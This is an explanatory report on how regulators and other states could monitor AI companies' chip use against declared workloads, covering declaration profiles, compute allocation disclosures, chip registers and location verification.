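# Monitoring compute use across AI deployments and checking it against what operators declare

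## What compute monitoring would check, and how much of it exists

Compute is the processing that AI chips do. Monitoring it means measuring how companies use their chips and comparing the result with what those companies declare. Governments and researchers are interested in compute monitoring because most rules on advanced AI, from a cap on training to a full pause, are hard to enforce when nobody outside a company can tell what its data centres are running. Experiments so far have mostly used a single chip or simulated data, and most of the institutions that monitoring would need exist only as proposals.

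Suppose a company runs 4,000 AI chips and tells a regulator that they serve a chatbot to paying customers. During the day this is true, but for six hours every night, when demand is low, the company secretly uses the same chips to train a new model. An inspector walking past the racks would notice nothing wrong, because the machines look the same whatever they compute. A power meter and the company's own software would show heavy use, but serving customers causes heavy use too. To catch the training, the regulator would need to know what serving a chatbot looks like in the measurements, how much serving the company actually did, how many chips are in the building, and whether the company has more elsewhere.

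### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or more specialised processors such as Google's TPUs. Operators wire them together into clusters, and a data centre houses one or more clusters.

Two units measure their use. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and lawmakers use totals of FLOP to say how much computing went into a model: as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip-hour is one chip for one hour, whatever the chip did in that hour. Utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that the work actually reaches, connects the two:

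operations = chips × seconds × top speed × utilisation

In the invented case, the night shift uses 4,000 chips × 6 hours × 30 nights = 720,000 chip-hours a month, a quarter of the 2.88 million available. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the training achieves 40% of that, the hidden training comes to about 10^24 FLOP a month. That is a tenth of the EU figure, so the training would reach it in ten months. A verifier who knew the exact chip-hours but assumed 20% utilisation would estimate half the true total.

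Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In each iteration, a forward pass runs a batch of data through the model, a backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the errors, and an optimiser update adjusts the parameters accordingly. Thousands of chips training one model together usually keep in step, so the whole site's power draw can rise and fall with each iteration. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this pattern in simulated data-centre power.

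Inference runs a trained model without changing its parameters. A language model does this in two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt, and in decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The phases load a chip differently, which matters when trying to recognise "serving customers" from outside. Kimpson (2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* and fitted a check to recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left prefill out of those recordings, the check flagged every stretch of prefill as suspicious, although prefill is an ordinary part of serving customers.

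The operator is the company or data centre whose chips are being monitored. The verifier is whoever checks the operator, such as an auditor, a regulator or another state. The declaration is the operator's statement of what a given set of its chips is doing during a given period.

### Declared and undeclared uses

The most useful map of the problem comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They separate checking that declared uses of compute comply with the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist, and divide each task in two. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

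- The declaration is accurate: the operator really did the training, inference or other work that it reports.
- The declared work obeys the rules, for instance because the model passed a required safety test.
- The declared clusters did no other work on a large scale.
- The operator has no undeclared clusters large enough to break the rules with.

If all four hold, compliance follows logically. The night-time training could violate any of them except the rule on safety tests, depending on how the company hides it. If the company invents customer traffic to fill the night hours, its declaration is inaccurate. If it reports only real traffic and calls the nights idle, it is making undeclared use of a declared cluster. If it moves the job to rented chips that it never registered, the violation occurs outside the declared cluster.

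Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will pick whichever route offers the lowest chance of detection, so the strength of the whole scheme is roughly the strength of its weakest part. Say a regulator would catch the training nine times in ten inside the declared cluster but only one time in ten on unregistered chips. Against a company that knows this, the regulator's real chance is about one in ten, and better meters in the declared cluster do nothing to raise it. (The rule of thumb ignores a company that spreads small violations over several routes. For that case they suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold that applies to each route.)

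This is why a check for undeclared uses has to cover much more than the company under suspicion. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project, says the standard way to get around almost any plan to slow AI development is to do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. He also describes a subtler loophole, in which a company does its research with another company's publicly available model, so the chips it uses appear in the other company's accounts.

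Chip ownership makes such coverage harder. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud providers. Inspecting only the property these two companies own would therefore miss nearly all of it. Epoch AI separately estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, even though OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. A United Nations brief (2025) gives a more hopeful view and lists as one advantage of compute that a small number of companies have so much of it. That concentration helps a verifier decide whom to ask first, but it does not show that the remaining chips are too few or too scattered for a prohibited training run.

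Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, which leaves out home computers and small laboratories. They also note that showing how a company trained a particular model takes less checking than showing that it did not train a model, because only the second claim requires a census of everyone's chips.

Compute monitoring would count chips rather than electricity, algorithms or data. Electricity has many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little space that an operator could store them almost anywhere.

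### Who is checking whom

How much of this monitoring a verifier needs depends on how far it trusts the operator. Trager's main distinction in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025) is between developers examining systems they fully control and outsiders examining systems someone else runs. Outsiders face all the developers' technical problems as well as the problem of trust. Among outsiders, it helps to distinguish auditors and regulators from rival states.

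A company checking its own compute use can read every log and question every team, so the difficulty is mostly bookkeeping. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so the same chips may legitimately train a model at one time and serve customers at another. Staff can also hide work from their own managers.

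An auditor or regulator depends on records that the company produces, and can rely on the law if those records are false. Whether that is enough depends on how much the company would gain by cheating. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that third parties audit companies' compute reports and that the reports be published through a channel where misreporting would be penalized. But they concede that their basic auditing method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown of AI development, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to evade the audits.

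Rival states trust each other very little. The host government may be helping the operator to cheat, and the verifier may suspect that the chips have hidden functions. The operator fears that inspection is a cover for stealing its models. Cankaya, in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, sketches equipment for this setting that operators could add to existing data centres and that would protect their secrets. He calls it a working draft and invites experts to correct it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that whether states can reach agreements on AI at all may depend on whether they can verify them.

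Evidence that satisfies one of these verifiers can be worthless to another. An internal review can sensibly start with usage readings from the operator's own software, but a rival state would have to assume that the operator had altered them. Kimpson's experiment uses the stricter assumption that the operator controls everything that runs on the chip. The verifier owns the current probe, and the operator cannot touch it.

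### From training rules to disclosure proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for enforcing rules on large training runs, and much of the present work builds on it. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how it produced those parameters. Governments would also track the chip supply chain, so that nobody could amass a large stock of unrecorded chips. This tracking addressed the problem of undeclared clusters two years before Baker and colleagues included it in their framework.

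By 2025, researchers were considering how to monitor deployment as well as training, and how to use several independent methods instead of one technical system. Baker and colleagues describe six: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A community was also forming around this work. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people, which Cankaya calls the first of its kind on verifying AI treaties. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May 2026 on how third parties can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Fewer people are building the equipment, and Perrigo (2026) describes them as "a small group of engineers" in the TIME article *The People Building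 a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

Researchers began taking measurements in 2026. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether usage readings from a single chip could distinguish language-model training from other work. Kimpson and his co-authors followed in October with their simulated facility. In November, Kimpson's own study of the H200 found that a check developed without examples of prohibited work could still flag nearly all of the training hidden among inference. That study used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so it does not give a detection rate for a cluster of thousands of chips.

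Two proposals for what companies should declare appeared the same month. Lifland called for regular, independently verified reports on how each company divides its compute, and a week later Dean and Larsen published a template for such reports, with compute measured in GPU-hours.

Researchers still disagree about which rule to make verifiable first. Under an inference-only rule, monitored chips may only run permitted models, so the night-time training in the invented case would be a breach whatever its size. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in this option and warns against pursuing it alone. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits. She considers this arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

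### What operates in December 2026

The basic data for compute monitoring already exists. Nvidia's data-centre chips report their utilisation, memory use and power draw, and companies divide their compute bills by purpose for their accounts. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. This is the closest thing to a public declaration of compute use by a leading developer, but it is far from one that a verifier could test. The figure is in dollars, which do not convert neatly into chip-hours when a company runs four makes of chip, and Anthropic does not disclose how it allocates spending between purposes.

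Outside scrutiny of AI companies is growing, but so far it concerns models and safeguards. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, some of whose staff will work inside the company. OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The companies that signed the White House's AI accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the auditor's task as monitoring model safety and reports no milestones on compute use. An earlier pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute, with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, used security features in chips to run confidential safety tests on models. It showed that an outsider can test a model without taking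 possession of it, but it did not establish what else the chips were doing.

As far as public sources show, no company, regulator or state has yet run a pilot that compares the measured use of a whole fleet of chips with the operator's declaration. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today", so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, written for people working in the field, reaches a similar conclusion about inference-only rules. It gives three alternative sufficient conditions, one of which is a proof that accounts for more than 95% of a cluster's computation, and its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

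In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought that, without substantial further research, determined operators could probably circumvent the chip features, network taps and sensors. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin with little preparation. In the invented case, an engineer who schedules the night jobs could expose the training without any new hardware, unless the company had confined the secret to a few loyal people.

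## Writing a declaration that can be checked

A usable declaration needs an operational profile, which restates the operator's claim as numbers and identifiers that a verifier can compare with readings. The statement that 4,000 chips serve a chatbot would be of little use to a regulator because it gives no other quantities, hours or places that measurements could contradict.

### The fields of a profile

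The United Nations brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check now or soon. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators, providers largely already hold the non-confidential data that show how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference.

A profile starts with a list of chips by serial number, model and site, because every later comparison depends on how many chip-hours are available. An operator with several kinds of chip must also state how it converts them into a common unit. Dean and Larsen suggest H100-equivalents and want companies to publish the conversion ratios. The period needs a start, an end and a recording interval, and the interval matters more than the period's length. If an operator secretly ran other work at night, hourly records would show chips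 staying busy as customer traffic fell, but a monthly average would hide that pattern.

The operator then declares the workload class, chosen from an agreed list, and the identity of each model. It can identify a finished model by a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the model's parameter file and changes if any parameter does. During training the parameters change constantly, so the operator can only fingerprint snapshots saved at agreed intervals. One of Cankaya's sample rules is that operators report both models and scaffolding, during and after training. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through long tasks, and the same model can do much more with better scaffolding.

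The profile should give chip-hours for every class, and also operations wherever a limit is stated in FLOP. The number of tokens is a useful cross-check on the hours declared for serving customers. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a verifier who knows the model's size can work out whether the declared tokens account for the declared hours.

Power and network traffic are the physical fields. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify work by its power consumption if a state were trying to evade the check. A power range is still useful for showing that chips declared idle are idle. Scher and Thiergart find network limits more promising. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to its parameters, which are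 far larger than the text sent to and from customers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else, fast enough for text but too slow for gradients.

Finally, before the period begins, the operator must state how far each quantity may vary and how it will announce changes. Otherwise it could explain any discrepancy by saying its plans had changed. Each amendment needs a time stamp, and the earlier version must stay on file. After a new model or a major software update, the verifier may also need to record a new reference for the declared work.

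### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, Lifland proposed regular reports, called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), that would break down a whole company's compute by class, such as AI research and development (R&D), safety research and external inference (serving customers). Third-party auditors would verify that the compute they can see is allocated as claimed and that the company has no other compute. Lifland would like the reports to be public but does not consider that essential.

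He wants to delay the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability, which he calls pacing. He argues that nearly every way of doing this, short of switching the chips off, depends on VCAD, even if the rule never mentions compute. If a rule made companies wait several months before using a new model internally, an auditor would have to tell internal work from external work, show that none of the internal work runs the new model, and account for all the remaining chips, since the company could secretly run the model on them. Rules that require safeguards lead to the same problem. They need some consequence for a company that lacks the safeguards, such as a halt to large training runs, and somebody then has to verify the halt in every data centre.

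"Nearly every" may be too strong for a government dealing with its own companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published three months earlier, suggests that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify an allocation if the penalties for lying were harsh. The company would still have to declare its allocation, but auditors could check it without a technical system.

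Watching only the largest training runs would miss smaller-scale research, though a government might also prefer it because those runs are few and conspicuous. Lifland argues that researchers would go on improving their algorithms while a run was delayed, and that the company could apply all the improvements at once when the run was approved. He calls this a software overhang. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next flagship model's pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A declaration limited to large runs would have shown a pause, and an outsider would have needed the allocation of all R&D compute to see how much research continued.

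In Dean and Larsen's template, an invented company that reports every two weeks discloses that 64% of its compute went to capabilities R&D, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to other R&D. Another 7% was idle, and 2% served customers in exchanges that the company later used for training. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error in such reports to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade it, though nobody has tested this.

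An error of that size would be tolerable for the change they want to verify, a fall in capabilities work from 66% of compute (the 64% plus the 2%) to 20%. But it would be far too large for anyone to prove that no big training run took place. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips, 6% of them would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 10^26 operations in a month, ten times the EU's figure.

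### Sorting the hard cases

Disputes over classes arise because the same work on a chip can serve different purposes. Generating text for a customer and generating text to train on may produce identical power readings. Dean and Larsen therefore want the log of every inference job to record whether its output feeds into training, so that the job can be classed by where its output goes.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the operator trains the model on the results. Rollouts are inference. Dean and Larsen put them under internal inference but count them as capabilities work when they help train a more capable model. A cap on training should include them, or a company could greatly expand this part of training without using any of its allowance. The simplest rule is to count rollouts as part of the training run they feed.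 A verifier could measure their chip-hours and tokens, and could look for graded attempts flowing to the training chips and updated parameters flowing back, which would not be needed for ordinary use by customers.

Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, poses a further problem because the company need not generate it on its own chips. An outside firm could generate the data as a paying customer and sell it back. AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Dean and Larsen would permit training on customer exchanges but count the compute as a separate item, even if the company paraphrases the text first. A ban is easier to audit, since finding one prohibited dataset is enough to prove a breach, but it rules out an ordinary source of training data. Under either rule, the auditor could compare the datasets listed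 for each training job with the inference logs and the company's purchases. A company might also stockpile data during a pause and train on it afterwards, so it should have to correct its earlier declaration when it uses the data.

A company may run evaluations, which test what a model can do, to decide whether a model is safe to release or to choose between two training methods. Only the second purpose advances capability. A workable rule would count an evaluation as safety work if it belongs to a test plan agreed with the auditor in advance, and as capabilities work otherwise. The plan should fix the number of attempts per task. *Beyond Compute* (2025) describes systems that make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one problem, so a company could hide a lot of other inference under an open-ended testing allowance. The auditor can estimate how many tokens the evaluation should use from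 the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the typical length of an answer.

Internal agents are harder because they start work of their own. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company grades their contribution from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously, but this scale doesn't measure how much compute the agents use or what they use it for. Dean and Larsen's log would link agents and the jobs they launch in both directions, so an agent's own compute could be given the same class as the work it was doing. Tokens, access keys and launched jobs are all measurable, but a reader still has to decide whether a long conversation about code amounted to AI research, and AI Futures Project expects auditors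 to need some practice at this.

Three competing rules deal with safety work that also improves capability. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capability as capabilities work. Anthropic used a more lenient rule for the figures it released in September, counting work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Reuters). A project that mostly helped safety but also made the model somewhat better could therefore count as capabilities work under the first rule and safety work under the second. AI Futures Project avoids this judgement by having companies publish the results and most of the code from a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later. A company could still use that share for capabilities research, but it would pay for the compute and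 its competitors would share the benefit.

Sensors cannot settle this last dispute. An auditor can measure the chip-hours, check that the work was published, and sample projects to see whether their labels are honest. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If mislabelled projects used 10% of that compute, the chance of drawing at least one would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If they used 1%, it would be 26%. Drawing a mislabelled project helps only if somebody can tell from the description that it is mislabelled.

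Readers cannot interpret a percentage, even an honest one, unless they know what it is a share of. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, and Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor all three. News outlets then reported the compute figures in incompatible ways. Soni wrote that safety took 6% of the compute used for AI research in a sample week, and 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave 12% as the share of research compute used by all AI-driven work,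 including work unrelated to safety. A declaration should give the chip-hours used for an activity and the total chip-hours from which its share is calculated.

### Coarse and fine declarations

A few percentages are easy to publish but hide a lot. The invented company with 64% of its compute in capabilities R&D could abandon thousands of small experiments and put everything into one enormous training run without changing any of its percentages. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the think tank IFP asks companies to separate pre-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other post-training, R&D that involves no training, and commercial inference. A report in that form would reveal the switch. Cankaya's design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, goes much further, using evidence that could identify every forward pass. In the online discussion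 of the design, he explains that he chose this evidence because a verifier could in principle use it to check any rule.

A detailed declaration helps competitors, because a breakdown by training method shows them which methods a company considers worth the money. Anthropic recently gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to internal data so it could estimate how fast the company's AI was improving. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic then redacted parts of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said explaining the speedup would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". He also admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

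IFP considers most of these concerns manageable. It believes the leading American and Chinese companies already know the industry-wide technical facts, and that the public interest in what each company does outweighs commercial sensitivity, except for some new breakthroughs. But IFP does not want the law to compel disclosure. Dean and Larsen would move the reports into financial disclosures or have regulation require them. Either approach seems better than voluntary disclosure when the figures are meant to prove compliance, because a company that can choose what to disclose can stop reporting when its figures look bad.

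Fine-grained declarations also produce more false alarms. If a profile has eight measured quantities and the verifier checks each one hourly for 30 days, it makes 5,760 comparisons. If ordinary variation takes a quantity outside its limits 1% of the time, the verifier will get about 58 alarms a month from an honest operator. Wider limits would reduce that number but let more cheating go undetected.

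Technical work can estimate this trade-off, but somebody has to choose a point on it. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026), in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable. The eventual treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

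A sensible compromise is to keep a detailed log for auditors and publish only totals, as Dean and Larsen propose. The kind of detail should also depend on the rule in force. Under an inference-only rule, the verifier needs exact model identities but not a breakdown of research methods, while under a cap on R&D, it needs the breakdown but not the exact identities.

### Compute as a measure of capability

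Even an accurate declaration of compute may not show what a company's models can do. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year. After three years, a developer could use 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that once needed 10^25, and the law would not apply. Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance over time, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

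Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that capability increasingly comes from scaffolding and from the compute used to run a model, neither of which appears in its training total. They also doubt that a regulator could easily keep such a threshold up to date. *Beyond Compute* similarly points out that a model well below a threshold can improve substantially after training, for example by learning to use a web browser.

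*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* quotes Heim and Koessler as saying that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it early in a model's life. This defense of compute thresholds is more modest than the claim critics attack. The correlation can persist as algorithms improve, because the same improvements increase the capabilities a large compute budget can produce, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Compute therefore remains a reasonable guide to which developers need attention, even as a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

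Declaring a company's whole compute allocation answers part of the objection, because it covers the experiments that lead to better algorithms and the inference that makes a finished model more capable. A threshold for single training runs misses both. Declaring the whole allocation also fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for regulating large developers as companies.

The rest of the objection stands, and AI Futures Project concedes this by recommending that governments test capabilities directly and adjust the compute limits to the results. It proposes that companies use at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, with tests of whether the remaining 5% still allows rapid progress. Large cuts may achieve less than they appear to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) notes that each step in capability needs several times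 more compute than the last. If a step needed ten times more, cutting R&D from 66% of compute to 20% would set a company back by about half a step.

### A profile for 10,000 GPUs

This example uses an invented cluster and invented figures. The cluster has 10,000 GPUs, which provide 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million GPU-hours over 30 days. Each GPU can perform 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of that in training. Including its share of the server's power, each GPU draws 1.2 kilowatts in training, 0.9 in other work and 0.3 when idle. The operator serves a model with 100 billion parameters and has agreed to a cap on capabilities R&D.

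| Field | Declared | Permitted variation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and site | 10,000 GPUs of one type in one building, listed by serial number | Up to 50 replacements, each logged | Chips fail, but the operator can always keep an exact list |
| Period | 30 days, recorded hourly | None; missing hours count as unverified | A monthly average would obscure night work |
| Serving customers | 4,320,000 GPU-hours (60%) | 10% either way, exchanged only with idle time | Customers determine demand |
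| Misuse classifiers | 360,000 GPU-hours (5%) | In proportion to serving | They read the same traffic |
| Training | 864,000 GPU-hours (12%) | At most 2% over | The operator schedules it, but must repeat work after faults |
| Rollouts, synthetic data, research agents and unplanned evaluations | 576,000 GPU-hours (8%) | At most 5% over | The length of answers is hard to predict |
| Safety research, including agreed evaluations | 360,000 GPU-hours (5%) | At most 5% over | A tight limit discourages relabelling |
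| Idle, spare or under repair | 720,000 GPU-hours (10%) | Absorbs changes in serving; chips must draw idle power | Hidden work could easily pass as idle time |
| Model identity | Fingerprints of the served model, the classifier and daily training snapshots | None | A fingerprint matches or it does not |
| Operations | Training: 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Serving: 12 trillion tokens, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Training: at most 5% over. Serving: in proportion to its hours | Better software can raise utilisation slightly |
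| Power | 8.8 megawatts on average, 7 to 10 in any hour | 5% either way on the average | Nights and restarts cause swings that largely even out over a month |
| Network traffic | At most 4 megabytes a second in or out of each 128-chip serving group | None, except when loading an announced model | This is ten times the expected average, which leaves room for busy hours |
| Changes | Planned changes announced 48 hours ahead, faults within 4 hours | None | The operator cannot wait for an alarm before explaining it |

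The network limit can be restrictive even with a loose tolerance. At about four bytes per token, 12 trillion tokens a month come to some 0.4 megabytes a second for each serving group. Exchanging one full set of gradients for the 100-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would move 200 gigabytes and take 14 hours at the permitted rate. Training repeats that exchange thousands of times. Compressing the gradients would make cheating easier, and a service that handled video would need a much higher limit.

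Most of the limits on hours are one-sided, because the operator breaks the cap only by doing too much R&D. If it used every permitted overrun in training, rollouts and safety research for extra training, it would gain about 64,000 GPU-hours a month, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and would need nine years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A uniform 10% tolerance on the whole cluster would have given it 720,000 GPU-hours a month and cut the time to ten months. The nine-year figure holds only if the verifier can confirm that customers received the declared tokens, that idle chips were idle, and that the operator has no undeclared GPUs elsewhere.

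## Finding the chips, sites and customers that must be covered

The operator in the 10,000-GPU example could pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months instead of nine years if it had another 3,000 GPUs of the same type in a building the verifier doesn't know about. Measurements at the declared cluster would still look normal. The extra chips could also be spread across several buildings, and Baker and colleagues want a verifier to rule out large collections of scattered chips as well as hidden data centres. The verifier therefore needs an inventory of chips, sites, owners and customers that does not depend on operators' declarations.

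### How many chips exist and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were operating, assuming chips take three months to go into service. It calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at that point, up from 63% in early 2024. The stock has grown since, but Epoch AI's breakdown by owner stops at the end of 2025.

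A scheme that registered every chip belonging to these five companies would therefore cover about 70% of the world's known AI compute, or about two-thirds if each company left out 5%. All five are American, so the US government could set it up alone. The scheme would cover many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, but not those that OpenAI rents from CoreWeave.

The remaining 29% comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Less than 2% of the remainder, gathered in one cluster, could perform 10^26 operations in a month.

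The ownership figures also give little information about where chips are. According to *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's total for China leaves out smuggled chips. There could be many of these, as GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that up to 40% of China's capacity for training AI relies on them. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

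### Building the inventory

A register can start from the records of five companies, because Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei account for the vast majority of dedicated AI chips, according to Epoch AI. It should cover production as well as sales. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google owns about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is in chips it designs itself. Nearly a fifth of the world's stock therefore consists of Google's own chips in its own data centres, and a list of Nvidia's customers would not cover those chips.

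The next step is to find out who owns each chip. Manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The register therefore has to track each serial number from the assembler to the owner and through every resale, as a vehicle register does. A sensible rule would keep the seller responsible for a chip until the buyer has registered it, and would require proof of destruction before anyone could remove a chip from the register.

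Sites need a register of their own, because the landlord, the owner of the servers, the cloud company and the customer may be four different firms. Legal advice published by Mondaq (2026) warns that data centres that only house other companies' servers may have assumed that export controls did not concern them. It recommends that they know which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. Malaysia intends to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each figure can be used as a rough check on the other.

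Inspectors can then compare the register with the racks. To find missing chips, they pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the listed chips are gone, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. To find unregistered chips, they have to pick racks from the floor plan and check the chips inside against the register.

An inspection can't find a site that nobody has reported. Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and electrical substations, but not which chips are in the building. Baker and colleagues treat them only as a less robust supplement to their six main methods. Power supply gives a better idea of the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, which a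 grid operator could hardly overlook, but one with 3,000 would need about 4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Electricity records, or gas records if a site generates its own power, can expose large unreported sites, but a verifier would have to find the small ones by tracing chips from the factory.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification uses the time a chip takes to reply. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

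maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a landmark server in Singapore receives a correct reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in China. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the likely limit is 400 kilometres.

A quick reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may come from either a distant chip or a congested network. The operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early, so it cannot make a distant chip look close as long as the key stays inside the chip. Several landmark servers can narrow the area further, but the method still locates a chip only to within a region. The area within 600 kilometres of Singapore, for example, includes much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Indonesia. This is precise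 enough to show that a chip has not reached China, but not to distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one across town.

Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the method has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law considers it unreliable and ineffective at scale.

Nvidia is extending a commercial version, its Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States must install it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines telemetry with response delays and covers over 100,000 GPUs. Even if each GPU had the computing power of three H100s, together they would make up only about 1.5% of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

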